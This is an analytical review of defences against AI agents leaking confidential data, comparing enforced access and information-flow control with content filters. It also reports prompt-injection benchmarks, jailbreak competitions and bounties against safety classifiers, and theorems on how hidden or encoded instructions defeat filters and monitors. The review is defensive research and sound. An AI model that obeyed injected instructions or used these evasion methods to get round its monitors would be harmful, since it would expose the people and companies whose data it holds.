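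The study compared prompting the agent not to send out confidential data with three enforced policies. Two applied the Bell–LaPadula rules, a classic military scheme, to an agent with top-secret or secret clearance. These rules let an agent read only files at or below its clearance and write only to recipients with at least that clearance. The third policy, like the rules for the pump company, blocked external email influenced by both untrusted input and sensitive data.

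| Safeguard | Successful attacks | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 5 of 5 | Sent the merger plans every time |
| Bell–LaPadula, top-secret clearance | 0 of 5 | Read the plans; FORGE blocked 9 external emails |
| Bell–LaPadula, secret clearance | 0 of 5 | Never saw the plans; FORGE blocked 9 attempts to list top-secret files and 2 external emails |
| Block on mixing untrusted and sensitive data | 0 of 5 | FORGE blocked 6 external emails |

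The agent's blocked emails to the attacker show that the injection was still influencing the model under all three policies.

Five trials are very few, though. An attack with a true success rate of 45% would still fail all five trials about one time in twenty. The gap between none of five and five of five is unlikely to be chance, but every trial used the same injected text and the same small model. A newer model might well have followed the written instruction.

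More trials of this attack wouldn't have added much, because it included no attempt to bypass FORGE. The guarantee assumes that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence. If both assumptions hold, the agent cannot send a forbidden email. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could bypass FORGE through a channel they haven't connected to it, such as a raw network connection.

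The agent also completed a harmless task in all five trials under every policy, but that task was an email to a colleague. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, an agent with secret clearance can't send an uncleared outsider anything, even a public price list, so the pump company couldn't use such an assistant to answer customers.

Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger test on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the results of tool calls. They ran 949 attacks five times against an agent using GPT-4o. When the only defence was to repeat the user's request after each batch of tool results, 14.1% of the attacks succeeded. Adding FORGE rules that checked whether the user had asked for an action and where its details came from reduced the rate to 0.9%, or 0.2% if attacks that FORGE fully blocked count as failures. The remaining successes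 were in the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE didn't check in this setup. With the rules, the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 62.5% instead of 83.7%.

Enforcement doesn't always reduce useful work. In simulated airline customer service, Palumbo and colleagues turned the airline's rules on cancellations, baggage and refunds into a FORGE policy. Average task success across three newer models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse. The gains were concentrated in tasks where FORGE had blocked an action. The agent could read the reason for the block and try again.

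### After the agent has read the note

Suppose the personnel department has its own assistant, which is allowed to open the note about the absent manager. Someone in the department asks it to tell a recruitment agency why the company needs temporary cover until March. Each step passes an ordinary permission check, but the assistant still reveals the manager's operation to an outsider.

The main objection to relying on access control, which filter builders stress, is that an agent may be allowed to read information that it isn't allowed to share. The objection applies to databases too. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) note in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* that some rules concern how a query combines data, not whether the user may read it. They cite a US law that requires schools to report test results separately for groups such as ethnic minorities, so that an overall average can't hide differences.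 An analyst might have permission to read every pupil's record and still break the law by publishing the overall average. Their system, FlowGuard, rewrites the analyst's query so that the database also counts the ethnic groups behind each result, and stops the query if a result combines more than one group.

Supporters of enforced access control reply that restrictions on information must still apply after it is shared. Saltzer and Schroeder called this "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser who needs a client's income figures but must not pass them to a company that compiles mailing lists. They also described an early system, ADEPT, which gave each new file the highest classification of any data used to create it. In 1975, they considered such systems rare and incomplete. The modern version is information-flow control, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*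 recommends adding to ordinary access control.

Silverlock proposes a cruder scheme in which reading protected data removes some of the agent's permissions for the rest of the task. The surrounding program withholds the data from the model until the tool checks and the network have both switched to the stricter rules. In his example, a finance agent reads a payment report and loses access to an outside support desk, so a hidden instruction to attach the account history to a support case fails. The agent can still report to the finance team, but only through a form that accepts a status and some totals but no free text.

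The personnel assistant could use a similar form for the recruitment agency, with fields for the job and the dates but not the reason. A form is less suitable for an apology to a customer. When an assistant writes freely, the surrounding software records which documents were in the context but not which sentences draw on them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that, for now, everything the model writes has to carry the restrictions on everything it read.

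## How many leaks filters catch

A sufficiently accurate filter could let the pump company's good reply through and stop the one that leaks, which a rule about which files the assistant has read could not do. Accidental leaks should be the easiest to catch.

### Passwords and keys in real code

Programmers often leave passwords and access keys in code that other people can read, and companies run scanners to find them. These are real leaks, and many of the secrets have a fixed format, so a filter should be good at catching them.

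Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine scanners on 818 public code repositories. Two people had already checked 97,479 suspicious strings by hand and confirmed 15,084 as secrets, 4,457 of them distinct. Results for four of the scanners show how much they differed:

| Scanner | Distinct secrets found | Alerts that were real |
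|---|---|---|
| Gitleaks | 88% | 46% |
| SpectralOps | 67% | 0.3% |
| TruffleHog | 52% | 6% |
| GitHub's own scanner | 36% | 75% |

No scanner did well at both finding secrets and avoiding false alarms. SpectralOps found two-thirds of the secrets but raised 1.5 million alerts. Most alerts from GitHub's scanner were correct, but it missed most of the secrets. Scanners missed secrets because of faulty patterns, missing rules, or attempts to reduce false alarms. One scanner skipped web pages to avoid false alarms, although they were among the five file types with the most secrets.

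Even Gitleaks' 88% is probably too high. The test set's candidates came from 761 search patterns, so it leaves out any secret that matched none of them. *AssetHarvester* (2024) reports that the test set was also built with Gitleaks and TruffleHog. On a set of 2,114 database secrets, the same nine scanners each found fewer than 41%.

False alarms are a bigger problem where secrets are rarer. *Argus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran TruffleHog on about 843,000 repositories from three code-hosting sites and got 4.4 million alerts. Security experts checked a random 2,000 and judged fewer than 3.4% to be real leaks. Most of the others were default values, placeholders, debugging output or repetitive text. In ten popular repositories with few real leaks, TruffleHog raised 370 false alarms, Gitleaks 635 and SpectralOps 637. A fourth scanner, Whispers, raised only 131, mainly because it reads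 fewer kinds of file.

Argus uses language models to examine each TruffleHog alert, the text around it and how the project uses the key. On 97 test cases, 96.4% of Argus's alerts were right, and it found 94.6% of the real leaks, compared with 46.4% for Gitleaks. But all 97 cases came from a TruffleHog scan, so the result shows how well Argus sorts TruffleHog's alerts and doesn't account for leaks that TruffleHog missed.

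A scanner can miss a secret because of the character that follows it. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, found that Gitleaks detected an Amazon access key in quotation marks but missed it when a closing bracket, comma or ampersand came straight after it. Ampersands often follow keys in web addresses. The fault affected six of the nine key types that Gitleaks could detect. Mishra's own scanner missed keys for the email service SendGrid that end in a hyphen, about one in 64. Both scanners had passed their developers' tests, which always put the key in a standard position.

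Mishra also shows that scanners can rank differently on different tests. On invented harmless strings, Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On real code from three other projects, Mishra's scanner raised 10, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

*Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) comes closest to an independent count of real leaks. In an authorised inspection of about 2,000 of one organisation's web applications, 113 were sending live passwords or keys to visitors' browsers, although they had passed the organisation's own scans. Gorijala had a language model list the secrets and another company's model check the list. The final list of 194 secrets includes 27 that only a human analyst had found.

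TruffleHog, the best of the conventional scanners, found 36.6% of the secrets. Gorijala's own scanner, designed for live websites, found 77.8%. Nine scanners together missed 27 secrets. The scanners did better when someone knew what to look for. On a subset of 129 secrets, TruffleHog found 7% with its standard rules and 49.6% after Gorijala added six rules for the most common kinds. These results all come from one organisation that relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud, so the percentages may not apply to others.

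### Personal data in ordinary text

The personnel note contains no passwords, so a filter has to recognise information about people in ordinary text to protect it. How well filters do this depends heavily on the type of information.

US Social Security numbers are fairly easy to detect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared four detectors with human annotations of 1,773 documents. Presidio, a free tool originally developed by Microsoft, found 97% of the documents that contained a Social Security number. Google's detector found 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. But the annotators recorded eleven types of sensitive information, seven of which none of the detectors could find. The detectors also couldn't distinguish a home address from an employer's.

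*Mind the Gap* (2026) measured Presidio's overall recall at 89% on one set of texts and 78% on a less familiar set, although Presidio still found every Social Security number. The share of its alerts that were correct fell only from 76% to 74%, so someone who reviewed only the alerts would have had little reason to suspect that it was missing more on the second set.

In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio caught 75% to 78% of the personal data in conversations between maths tutors and students, but only about a quarter of its alerts were right because it mistook numbers in the exercises for personal data. Several language models had similar recall and far fewer false alarms. The difference in recall was much larger in *REDACT* (2026), where Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Agreement on which items were most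 sensitive was weak, so the exact figures are less certain.

Strict limits on false alarms can greatly lower recall. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) adjusted several detectors so that each wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one type of data. On one set of test sentences, their own detector then found 92% of the Social Security numbers and NVIDIA's found 49%. On another set, both found at least 97%, but NVIDIA had trained its detector on data from the same source.

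The scores also depended on who decided what counted as personal data. Hsu and Berlin had relabelled the first test set using their own definitions. When they scored their detector against the original labels, its recall on Social Security numbers fell from 92% to 24%, although its output was the same. The original labels were often broad. For example, they counted "YV9022888" as a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", where nothing else suggests a passport.

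The detector covers twelve types of structured identifier, such as phone numbers and bank account numbers. "He is recovering from surgery" contains none of them, so the detector would miss the pump company's leak even with perfect recall on all twelve.

### A careful test on invented prompts

Park and colleagues tested PolicyGuard, their language model given a written policy, on 2,000 prompts in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. They refined the policy on some of the prompts, then froze it and tested it once on the other 927. They kept prompts built from the same template in the same group, so they couldn't tune the policy to the wording of the final test.

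PolicyGuard stopped 355 of the 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and wrongly stopped 17 of the 559 harmless ones (3.0%). It made no mistakes on a separate set of 217 prompts that the policy's author had never seen. With a one-line instruction instead of the detailed policy, the same model stopped only 60.1% of sensitive prompts.

The share of leaks stopped also depended on the model. With the same policy, Ministral 8B stopped 89.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1%. Park and colleagues' abstract gives the range across the four models as 86.4% to 96.5%, a range that excludes Llama's 64.1%.

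The test differed considerably from screening an office assistant's email, because PolicyGuard checked prompts that programmers send to a coding model rather than messages that an agent sends to other people. Park and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves because companies keep real ones private. More than a quarter of the prompts they labelled sensitive were attempts to manipulate the filter, so the 96.5% figure doesn't measure only how many leaks it catches. Four of the 13 misses were confidential business information that carried no marking. A sentence about a colleague's operation would carry no marking either, and such sentences may be more common in real messages than in the test.

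### One million messages

About 40% of the prompts in PolicyGuard's final test were sensitive, and 95% of its alarms were right. Leaks are presumably much rarer in a company's everyday messages, and this changes what an alarm means. If *r* is the filter's recall, *f* its false-positive rate and *p* the share of messages that leak something, then:

share of alarms that are real = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

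If 100 of every million messages were leaks (*p* = 0.0001) and PolicyGuard's rates stayed the same, it would catch about 96 leaks, miss three or four, and stop about 30,000 harmless messages. Only about one alarm in 310 would be for an actual leak.

The same calculation for Park and colleagues' other results gives:

| Filter | Leaks caught, out of 100 | Harmless messages stopped | Alarms that are real |
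|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard with its main model | 96 | 30,000 | 1 in 310 |
| Same model, policy rewritten as structured data | 93 | 13,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Ministral 8B | 90 | 63,000 | 1 in 700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86 | 18,000 | 1 in 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 147,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

A filter with lower recall can be the better choice. Rewriting the policy as structured data would let about four more leaks through but block 17,000 fewer harmless messages. A company might well accept that tradeoff if the leaks would be minor, but not if each one could expose a patient's medical history.

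These figures depend heavily on the assumption of 100 leaks per million messages. An agent that handles confidential files all day may leak far more often than the average employee. If one message in ten were a leak, 78% of PolicyGuard's alarms would be real. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested leaked more often than that, though in tasks chosen to provoke leaks. A filter that would raise too many false alarms on all of a company's email might therefore work well on one risky agent.

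### Thresholds and the people who review alarms

Many filters score each message and act when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more leaks through. If 100 of every million messages contain leaks, a filter must wrongly stop no more than about one harmless message in 10,000 for at least half of its alarms to be real. PolicyGuard wrongly stopped harmless messages at 300 times that rate. Even the strict limit that Hsu and Berlin chose would allow 1,000 false alarms per million messages for each type of data, and up to 12,000 for all twelve types.

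If a reviewer spent two minutes on each of PolicyGuard's 30,000 alarms, the work would take about 1,000 hours, or more than ten hours for each real leak. A reviewer who has just dismissed 300 false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. Basak and colleagues cite a warning that a high rate of false alarms can be as bad as missing every leak, because people stop using the tool.

A company could have a second filter check the first one's alarms. If both were as accurate as PolicyGuard and their mistakes were unrelated, the remaining alarms would include about 93 real leaks and 900 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. In practice, both filters would probably make mistakes on some of the same messages. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a similar arrangement in simulated security monitoring. A language model that reviewed the alerts cut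 false alarms from between 11 and 30 a day to two or three in the quieter systems, but it also dismissed real attacks.

False alarms may be less of a problem when the sender is an AI agent, because the surrounding software can send the draft back for revision without involving a person. But if the pump assistant responds to a false alarm by removing the colleague's name, the customer still won't know whom to contact. False alarms are also more acceptable in some uses of AI than in others, which Sasidharan and colleagues give as one reason for PayPal's separate filtering policies.

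### Leaks that nobody counts

A company can estimate how many of its alarms are real by reviewing a sample of them. To calculate recall, it also needs to know how many leaks got through, and people rarely discover those. A customer who reads about her contact's operation may not know that the company meant to keep it private. Searching for missed leaks by hand is impractical when they are rare. At PolicyGuard's rates and 100 leaks per million messages, a reviewer would have to read an average of about 277,000 messages that the filter had passed to find one leak.

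Vendors can easily count what their products block, but that count is a poor measure of recall. It can rise because the filter has improved, employees are leaking more, or there are more false alarms. Some developers publish recall figures. Aikido Security advertises 98.6% recall on a public dataset for Betterleaks, a scanner it sponsors. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that replaces personal details with invented ones before a prompt reaches a language model, and reports that no real details got through in 1,124 test queries. Such results measure how well a tool handles secrets that somebody has already identified in a fixed collection of text.

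Testing scanners against a list of secrets that scanners compiled overstates their recall. In Gorijala's study, the nine scanners together found 167 of the 194 secrets. If Gorijala had treated those 167 as the complete list, the best scanner's recall would have been 90% instead of 78%. Even the list of 194 leaves out any secret that both the language model and the analyst overlooked.

A filter also can't count leaks through channels it doesn't inspect. Gorijala describes ways that keys can reach a website, and some of them bypass code scanners. For instance, the software that assembles the site may insert a key after the code has been scanned, so even a perfectly accurate scanner would miss it. Similarly, a filter on the pump assistant's email wouldn't record what the assistant typed into a supplier's web form.

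One partial solution is to plant invented leaks in test messages and count how many the filter stops. This measures recall on the kinds of leak the testers thought of and can reveal faults like those Mishra found. It can't show how often other kinds occur or whether the filter catches them.

No published study appears to have independently identified the leaks in an organisation's real email, or in the messages its AI agents sent, and then measured how many a filter caught. Gorijala's study comes closest to independent ground truth, but it covers only passwords and keys in one organisation's web applications.

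## How filters hold up against deliberate evasion

Most of the leaks in the tests on passwords and personal data were accidental, but an attacker who wants the pump company's personnel note can disguise the output and keep trying. Theorists have proved that no filter can stop every such attempt. Experiments show how much work it takes to get past particular filters.

### Forbidden meanings

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, define censorship as a function applied to the text entering or leaving a model. If *P* is the set of permitted texts, then:

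f(x) = x if x is in P, and otherwise some permitted text x′, such as "I am unable to answer"

Censorship is syntactic if it depends only on the characters in the text, as with a list of banned words, and semantic if it depends on the meaning. A rule against telling customers about staff illnesses is semantic because it covers any mention of an employee's surgery, in any wording or language.

Semantic censorship is hardest when the text is a computer program, because the meaning of a program is what it does. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour belongs to a given class, unless the class includes all behaviours or none. So no filter can block every malicious program and pass every harmless one. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they expect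 the problem to stay hard, given how much antivirus software struggles with programs written to evade it.

Their next argument covers ordinary text of limited length. If a message is forbidden, a coded version should be forbidden too, provided the recipient can decode it. But the filter has no information about which codes the recipient knows. "Your pumps ship on Tuesday" could mean that the account manager has had an operation, if the sender and recipient had agreed on that. Any permitted text might be a coded version of a forbidden one, so a filter that must never be wrong has to block everything or allow everything.

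An attacker can also piece together forbidden information from permitted outputs. Suppose the assistant tells a customer in one email that her contact is away until March, and in another that the company arranges long-term cover only for medical leave. Together the emails reveal that the contact is ill, but a filter that checks each email separately would pass both. Even a filter that permits only two different outputs can let out a whole document, one binary digit at a time, if the model cooperates and the attacker can ask enough questions.

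Glukhov and colleagues add that the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, which sometimes requires already knowing the secret. They recommend treating censorship as a security problem and using access control to keep untrusted inputs away from sensitive tools and data.

### Filters that cannot compute enough

A filter can also fail because it doesn't have time to work out what a text contains. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove this using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. In the standard version, the setter multiplies two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and asks for:

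r^(2^t) mod n

This is the remainder after squaring *r* a total of *t* times and dividing by *n*. Cryptographers assume that anyone who knows only *n* has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra computers don't help. The setter knows *p* and *q*, so they can first replace the exponent 2^t with its remainder when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. Then 2^10 is 1,024, which leaves 4 when divided by 20, and the answer is 2^4 = 16. Everyone else has to square ten times to get the same answer, and the setter can make *t* as large as they like.

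If an attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, a model with enough time to solve it can follow the instruction, while the prompt looks innocent to a much faster filter. Ball and colleagues prove five results of this kind. A filter is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size, which is true of almost any software a company could run.

| Filter covered | Situation in which it fails | Assumption |
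|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter that runs much faster than the model | The model is built to solve puzzles hidden in prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Any efficient prompt filter | The model and the attacker share a secret key | Some functions are easy to compute but impractical to reverse |
| Any efficient prompt filter | The attacker uses a public key that belongs to the model | Public-key encryption exists |
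| Any efficient output filter, even one that runs for longer than the model | The model's answers contain a harm that only a very long computation would reveal | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Filter that rewrites prompts within set limits | The hidden instruction survives the rewriting | Text can carry a hidden mark that survives the same rewriting |

The output filter in the fourth row receives the prompt as well as the answer. Glukhov and colleagues had left that case open, since their strict result covers only filters given the output alone. All five results concern filters outside the model, which have no access to its weights or internal workings.

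### Where the theorems apply

Each of Ball and colleagues' results shows that a model that defeats the filter can exist, but not that any model in use does so. They accept that their constructions are contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in practice. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

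Most of these arguments hold only if the model cooperates with the attacker. An agent can do this even if its developer is honest, because following an injected instruction means cooperating with whoever wrote it. But the customer and the assistant have not agreed on a code in advance, so her email would have to explain one, and a filter on incoming mail might detect the explanation.

In an accidental leak, nobody cooperates to hide the information and the message isn't encoded. Ball and colleagues state that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge, and it is fairly easy to judge in a plain sentence telling a customer about someone else's surgery. Filters do miss such sentences, but for the reasons seen in the accuracy tests.

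The theorems also require a filter to be perfect. Glukhov and colleagues' filter has to block every text that might be a disguised message, whereas a company that tolerates some risk can let "Your pumps ship on Tuesday" through. Even when an attack has been proven to exist, only testing can show how long it takes to find.

### A competition to guard a secret

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the results of a competition at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. Teams built defences for a chatbot that held a short secret, then attacked each other's defences. Each defence could combine instructions to the model, a filter written in ordinary code and a filter that used a language model. The organisers rejected defences that made the chatbot useless for other questions, which left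 44.

Attackers broke all 44 defences at least once. Only 5,461 of their 137,063 chats (4%) got the secret, but attackers could keep trying, and teams eventually broke the defence they were attacking in 610 of 1,186 team-defence pairings (51%). Of the successful chats, 32% had more than one message from the attacker, compared with 18% of the failed ones.

The three winning defences all used code that searched for the exact secret and some altered versions of it. The teams put little trust in language models as filters. One used its model only to restore capital letters, because the model made unwanted edits when given harder tasks. Another relied little on its model because attackers could adapt to it, and the third didn't use one.

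The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are very old models, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The arrangement was also poor, because the secret was in the model's context during every conversation with an attacker, and access control would have kept it out.

### Classifiers for dangerous content

The most heavily tested filters are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Testers mainly look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field.

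Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of its first classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far too many harmless questions to be usable. A more practical version cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. One participant in a later bounty programme found a universal jailbreak.

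Cunningham and colleagues then found that attackers could get past the classifiers by eliciting answers that looked harmless unless read alongside the question. The researchers tested three newer designs that check both the question and the answer, and compared them with their own build of the earlier system. An attack is "high-risk" here if it gets at least half the detail an unguarded model would give on more than five of eight questions.

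| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Added computing cost, relative to the earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, with separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
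| Final system, with a first check on the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system is clearly cheaper than the earlier one, adding only about 1% to the cost of running the model. The gain in security is less certain because the counts of high-risk attacks are so small. At the earlier system's rate, testers would have expected about four in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

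The final system's first stage reads the numbers the model computes while it writes. Ball and colleagues' theorems don't cover this stage because they apply to filters that can't access the model's internal computations, but it may still be vulnerable to the attacks Ball and colleagues describe.

People outside the bounty programme have done better than those inside it. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts using automated tools and substantial effort found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, which nobody in the programme had done. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports an automated universal jailbreak of constitutional classifiers that took about $330 and 660,000 queries. The institute doesn't say which version it attacked, but its account of the earlier testing fits the first one.

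Government testers can have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave them prototypes and unprotected models to compare. Their results are better evidence of which attacks are possible than of what a typical attacker would manage.

### What evasion costs

Defenders of filtering reply that a filter is worth having if it makes attacks take much more effort, even if it can't make them impossible. There is good evidence that some filters do this. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of its staff, reports that finding one took ten minutes for one model and seven hours for another released six months later. Davies attributes such gains to developers' effort on safeguards and finds only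 a weak link with the model's capability. Protection also varies by type of content. Biological safeguards took about five hours to break, while those against other harmful content took ten minutes.

Evading a filter can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions using two methods of evading the classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and 32% with the other. Such answers might be useless to someone who needs correct instructions for a weapon.

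These obstacles protect the personnel note much less. A universal jailbreak has to produce long, accurate answers to many questions, but a single garbled phrase about an operation and a return in March would give the customer what she wanted. We therefore can't use the hours that testers spent on weapons questions to estimate how long the pump company's filter would resist evasion.

Automation is also reducing the effort needed to find jailbreaks. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, people testing a biological classifier spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for one question out of eight. Anvil, an automated tester that Anthropic built from its Claude model, found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biological test settings and matched them in the other. In a separate information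 security test, it found a substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. Estimates of attackers' effort based on human testers may already be far too high.

Defenders also expect to notice repeated attempts, and an attacker who needs 660,000 queries should stand out. UK AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a filter that judges each one separately struggles against such attacks. But nobody has measured how much this would help against the institute's own attack. The attack also defeated a similar OpenAI filter, but the institute ran those tests on accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans. It expects ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. The attack also took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's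 help.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a new monitoring method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation just after it replies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious ones. The method has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. However, the percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so an attack that fooled both wouldn't lower them.

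Banning accounts is harder when the attack arrives by email. A stranger who writes to the pump assistant has no account with the company and can easily get a new address. But she learns less from each failure than someone attacking a chatbot directly, because a blocked reply never reaches her.

The defenders also argue that a filter works better when it is given the information it protects, as Shim and colleagues' content check is. These experiments offer only indirect evidence, because neither compared the same filter with and without the protected information. Letting the filter read the question along with the answer roughly halved the rate of high-risk attacks in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, but the extra information was the conversation, not a list of protected facts. The winning filters at SaTML had the exact secret, and attackers still got past them.

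A filter makes evasion harder only where it is running and the surrounding software acts on its flags. During the first test of constitutional classifiers, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports an 11-month gap when anyone using the contractors' route would have faced no biological classifier.

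## Following information through a paraphrase or a summary

In information-flow control, software outside the model labels each piece of data, copies the label to whatever the agent makes from that data, and checks the label before anything leaves. Unlike a filter, it doesn't have to recognise a secret in new wording. The FORGE rules for the pump company were a simple example of information-flow control.

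Engineers have long used labels to track information through ordinary software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions labels on processor instructions, program variables and files, and labels that follow data from one computer to another. An ordinary program's code shows which values go into a result, but a language model leaves no record of which parts of its input went into its output.

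### Labels and how they combine

Denning (1976) formalized the method mathematically in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Each piece of data belongs to a security class, and the classes form a lattice, so any two classes A and B have a join, written A ⊔ B, which is the least strict class that is at least as strict as both. For example, the join of public and secret is secret. Data may move from one class to another only if the second is at least as strict as the first.

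*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a system called FIDES. One label in FIDES lists the people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. The join is the overlap between the lists, so adding a source can shorten the list but never lengthen it. A separate label records trust, and a text made from anything untrusted is untrusted.

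Suppose the pump company's assistant has read the price list, the customer's email and the personnel note. It then writes a one-line summary: "Forty pumps quoted; usual contact unwell until spring." The labels might be:

| Text | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Price list | Anyone | Trusted |
| Customer's email | Customer, sales manager | Untrusted |
| Personnel note | Personnel department, sales manager | Trusted |
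| One-line summary | Sales manager | Untrusted |

The summary shares no words with "He is recovering from surgery and returns in March on reduced pay", but the note's restrictions still apply to it. Its list of readers is shorter than any of the others. The personnel department is not allowed to read it either, because nobody gave that department access to the customer's email.

Before the assistant sends a message, the software compares the message's permitted readers, S, with its recipients, R. It allows the message only if every recipient is a permitted reader:

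R ⊆ S

The summary can go to the sales manager but not to the customer. As with FORGE, rewording makes no difference. Even "Your pumps ship on Tuesday", which a perfect filter would have to block as a possible coded message, carries the note's label if the assistant wrote it after reading the note.

Costa and colleagues' basic rule gives everything the model writes the join of all the labels in its context. The check would therefore also block a message that said only "Forty pumps quoted", just as FORGE blocked the good reply. This spread of strict labels to harmless text is called label creep, and it is the method's main drawback.

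### A codename that disappears

Many companies protect a confidential project by searching outgoing messages for its name. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, show how this can fail when several agents pass information along. In their example, a research department is working on a secret project called Titan. Its agent records a bug fix, and the marketing department's agent puts the news in an email to customers. Two rewordings are enough to remove every trace of the name:

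| Text | Search for "Titan" | Label from the original record |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication | Match | No outside readers |
| Resolved authentication issue in flagship project | No match | No outside readers |
| Improved login security | No match | No outside readers |

Wu and Gong made up this chain as an illustration, and it shows a weakness of labels as well as of keywords. A customer who reads "Improved login security" learns nothing about Titan, but the label would block the sentence anyway. A customer who reads the summary about the account manager, however, would still learn that the manager is ill.

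Wu and Gong's own system, Distributed Sentinel, attaches a signed token to each message between agents, identifying the record that the information came from. When the marketing agent tries to email customers, a program running alongside it queries the research department's program to check whether that record permits outside readers. The reply is only yes or no, so the marketing agent doesn't find out why the project is secret.

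They tested Distributed Sentinel on 200 workflows they had written themselves, 160 of which broke a company rule. It caught 96% of the violations, compared with 74% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, judging each action separately, and 48% for a set of keyword rules. In the 20 cases where information passed through several agents or tools, Distributed Sentinel caught all of them, GPT-5.4 caught 16 and the keyword rules caught 13. But the published accuracy figures imply that Distributed Sentinel also blocked about a quarter of the 40 legitimate workflows, while the other two methods blocked none.

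Wu and Gong prove that their labels survive any rewording, assuming each label comes from a record of the data's origin. Their prototype doesn't fully meet this assumption. It uses a language model to work out from an agent's text which data the agent is using, so the labels again depend on the wording. In a small test of paraphrased references, a model identified both the data and its destination correctly in only five of eight cases.

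### What one run can reveal

A program that checks labels at every exit is a reference monitor. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, summarises a theorem that Schneider published in 2000 on the limits of what such a monitor can enforce. The monitor must decide whether to stop a run using only what has happened so far in that run, so it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run breaks at a definite moment. "Send no outside email after opening a personnel file" is a safety property, because the monitor can stop the run when the agent tries to send the email.

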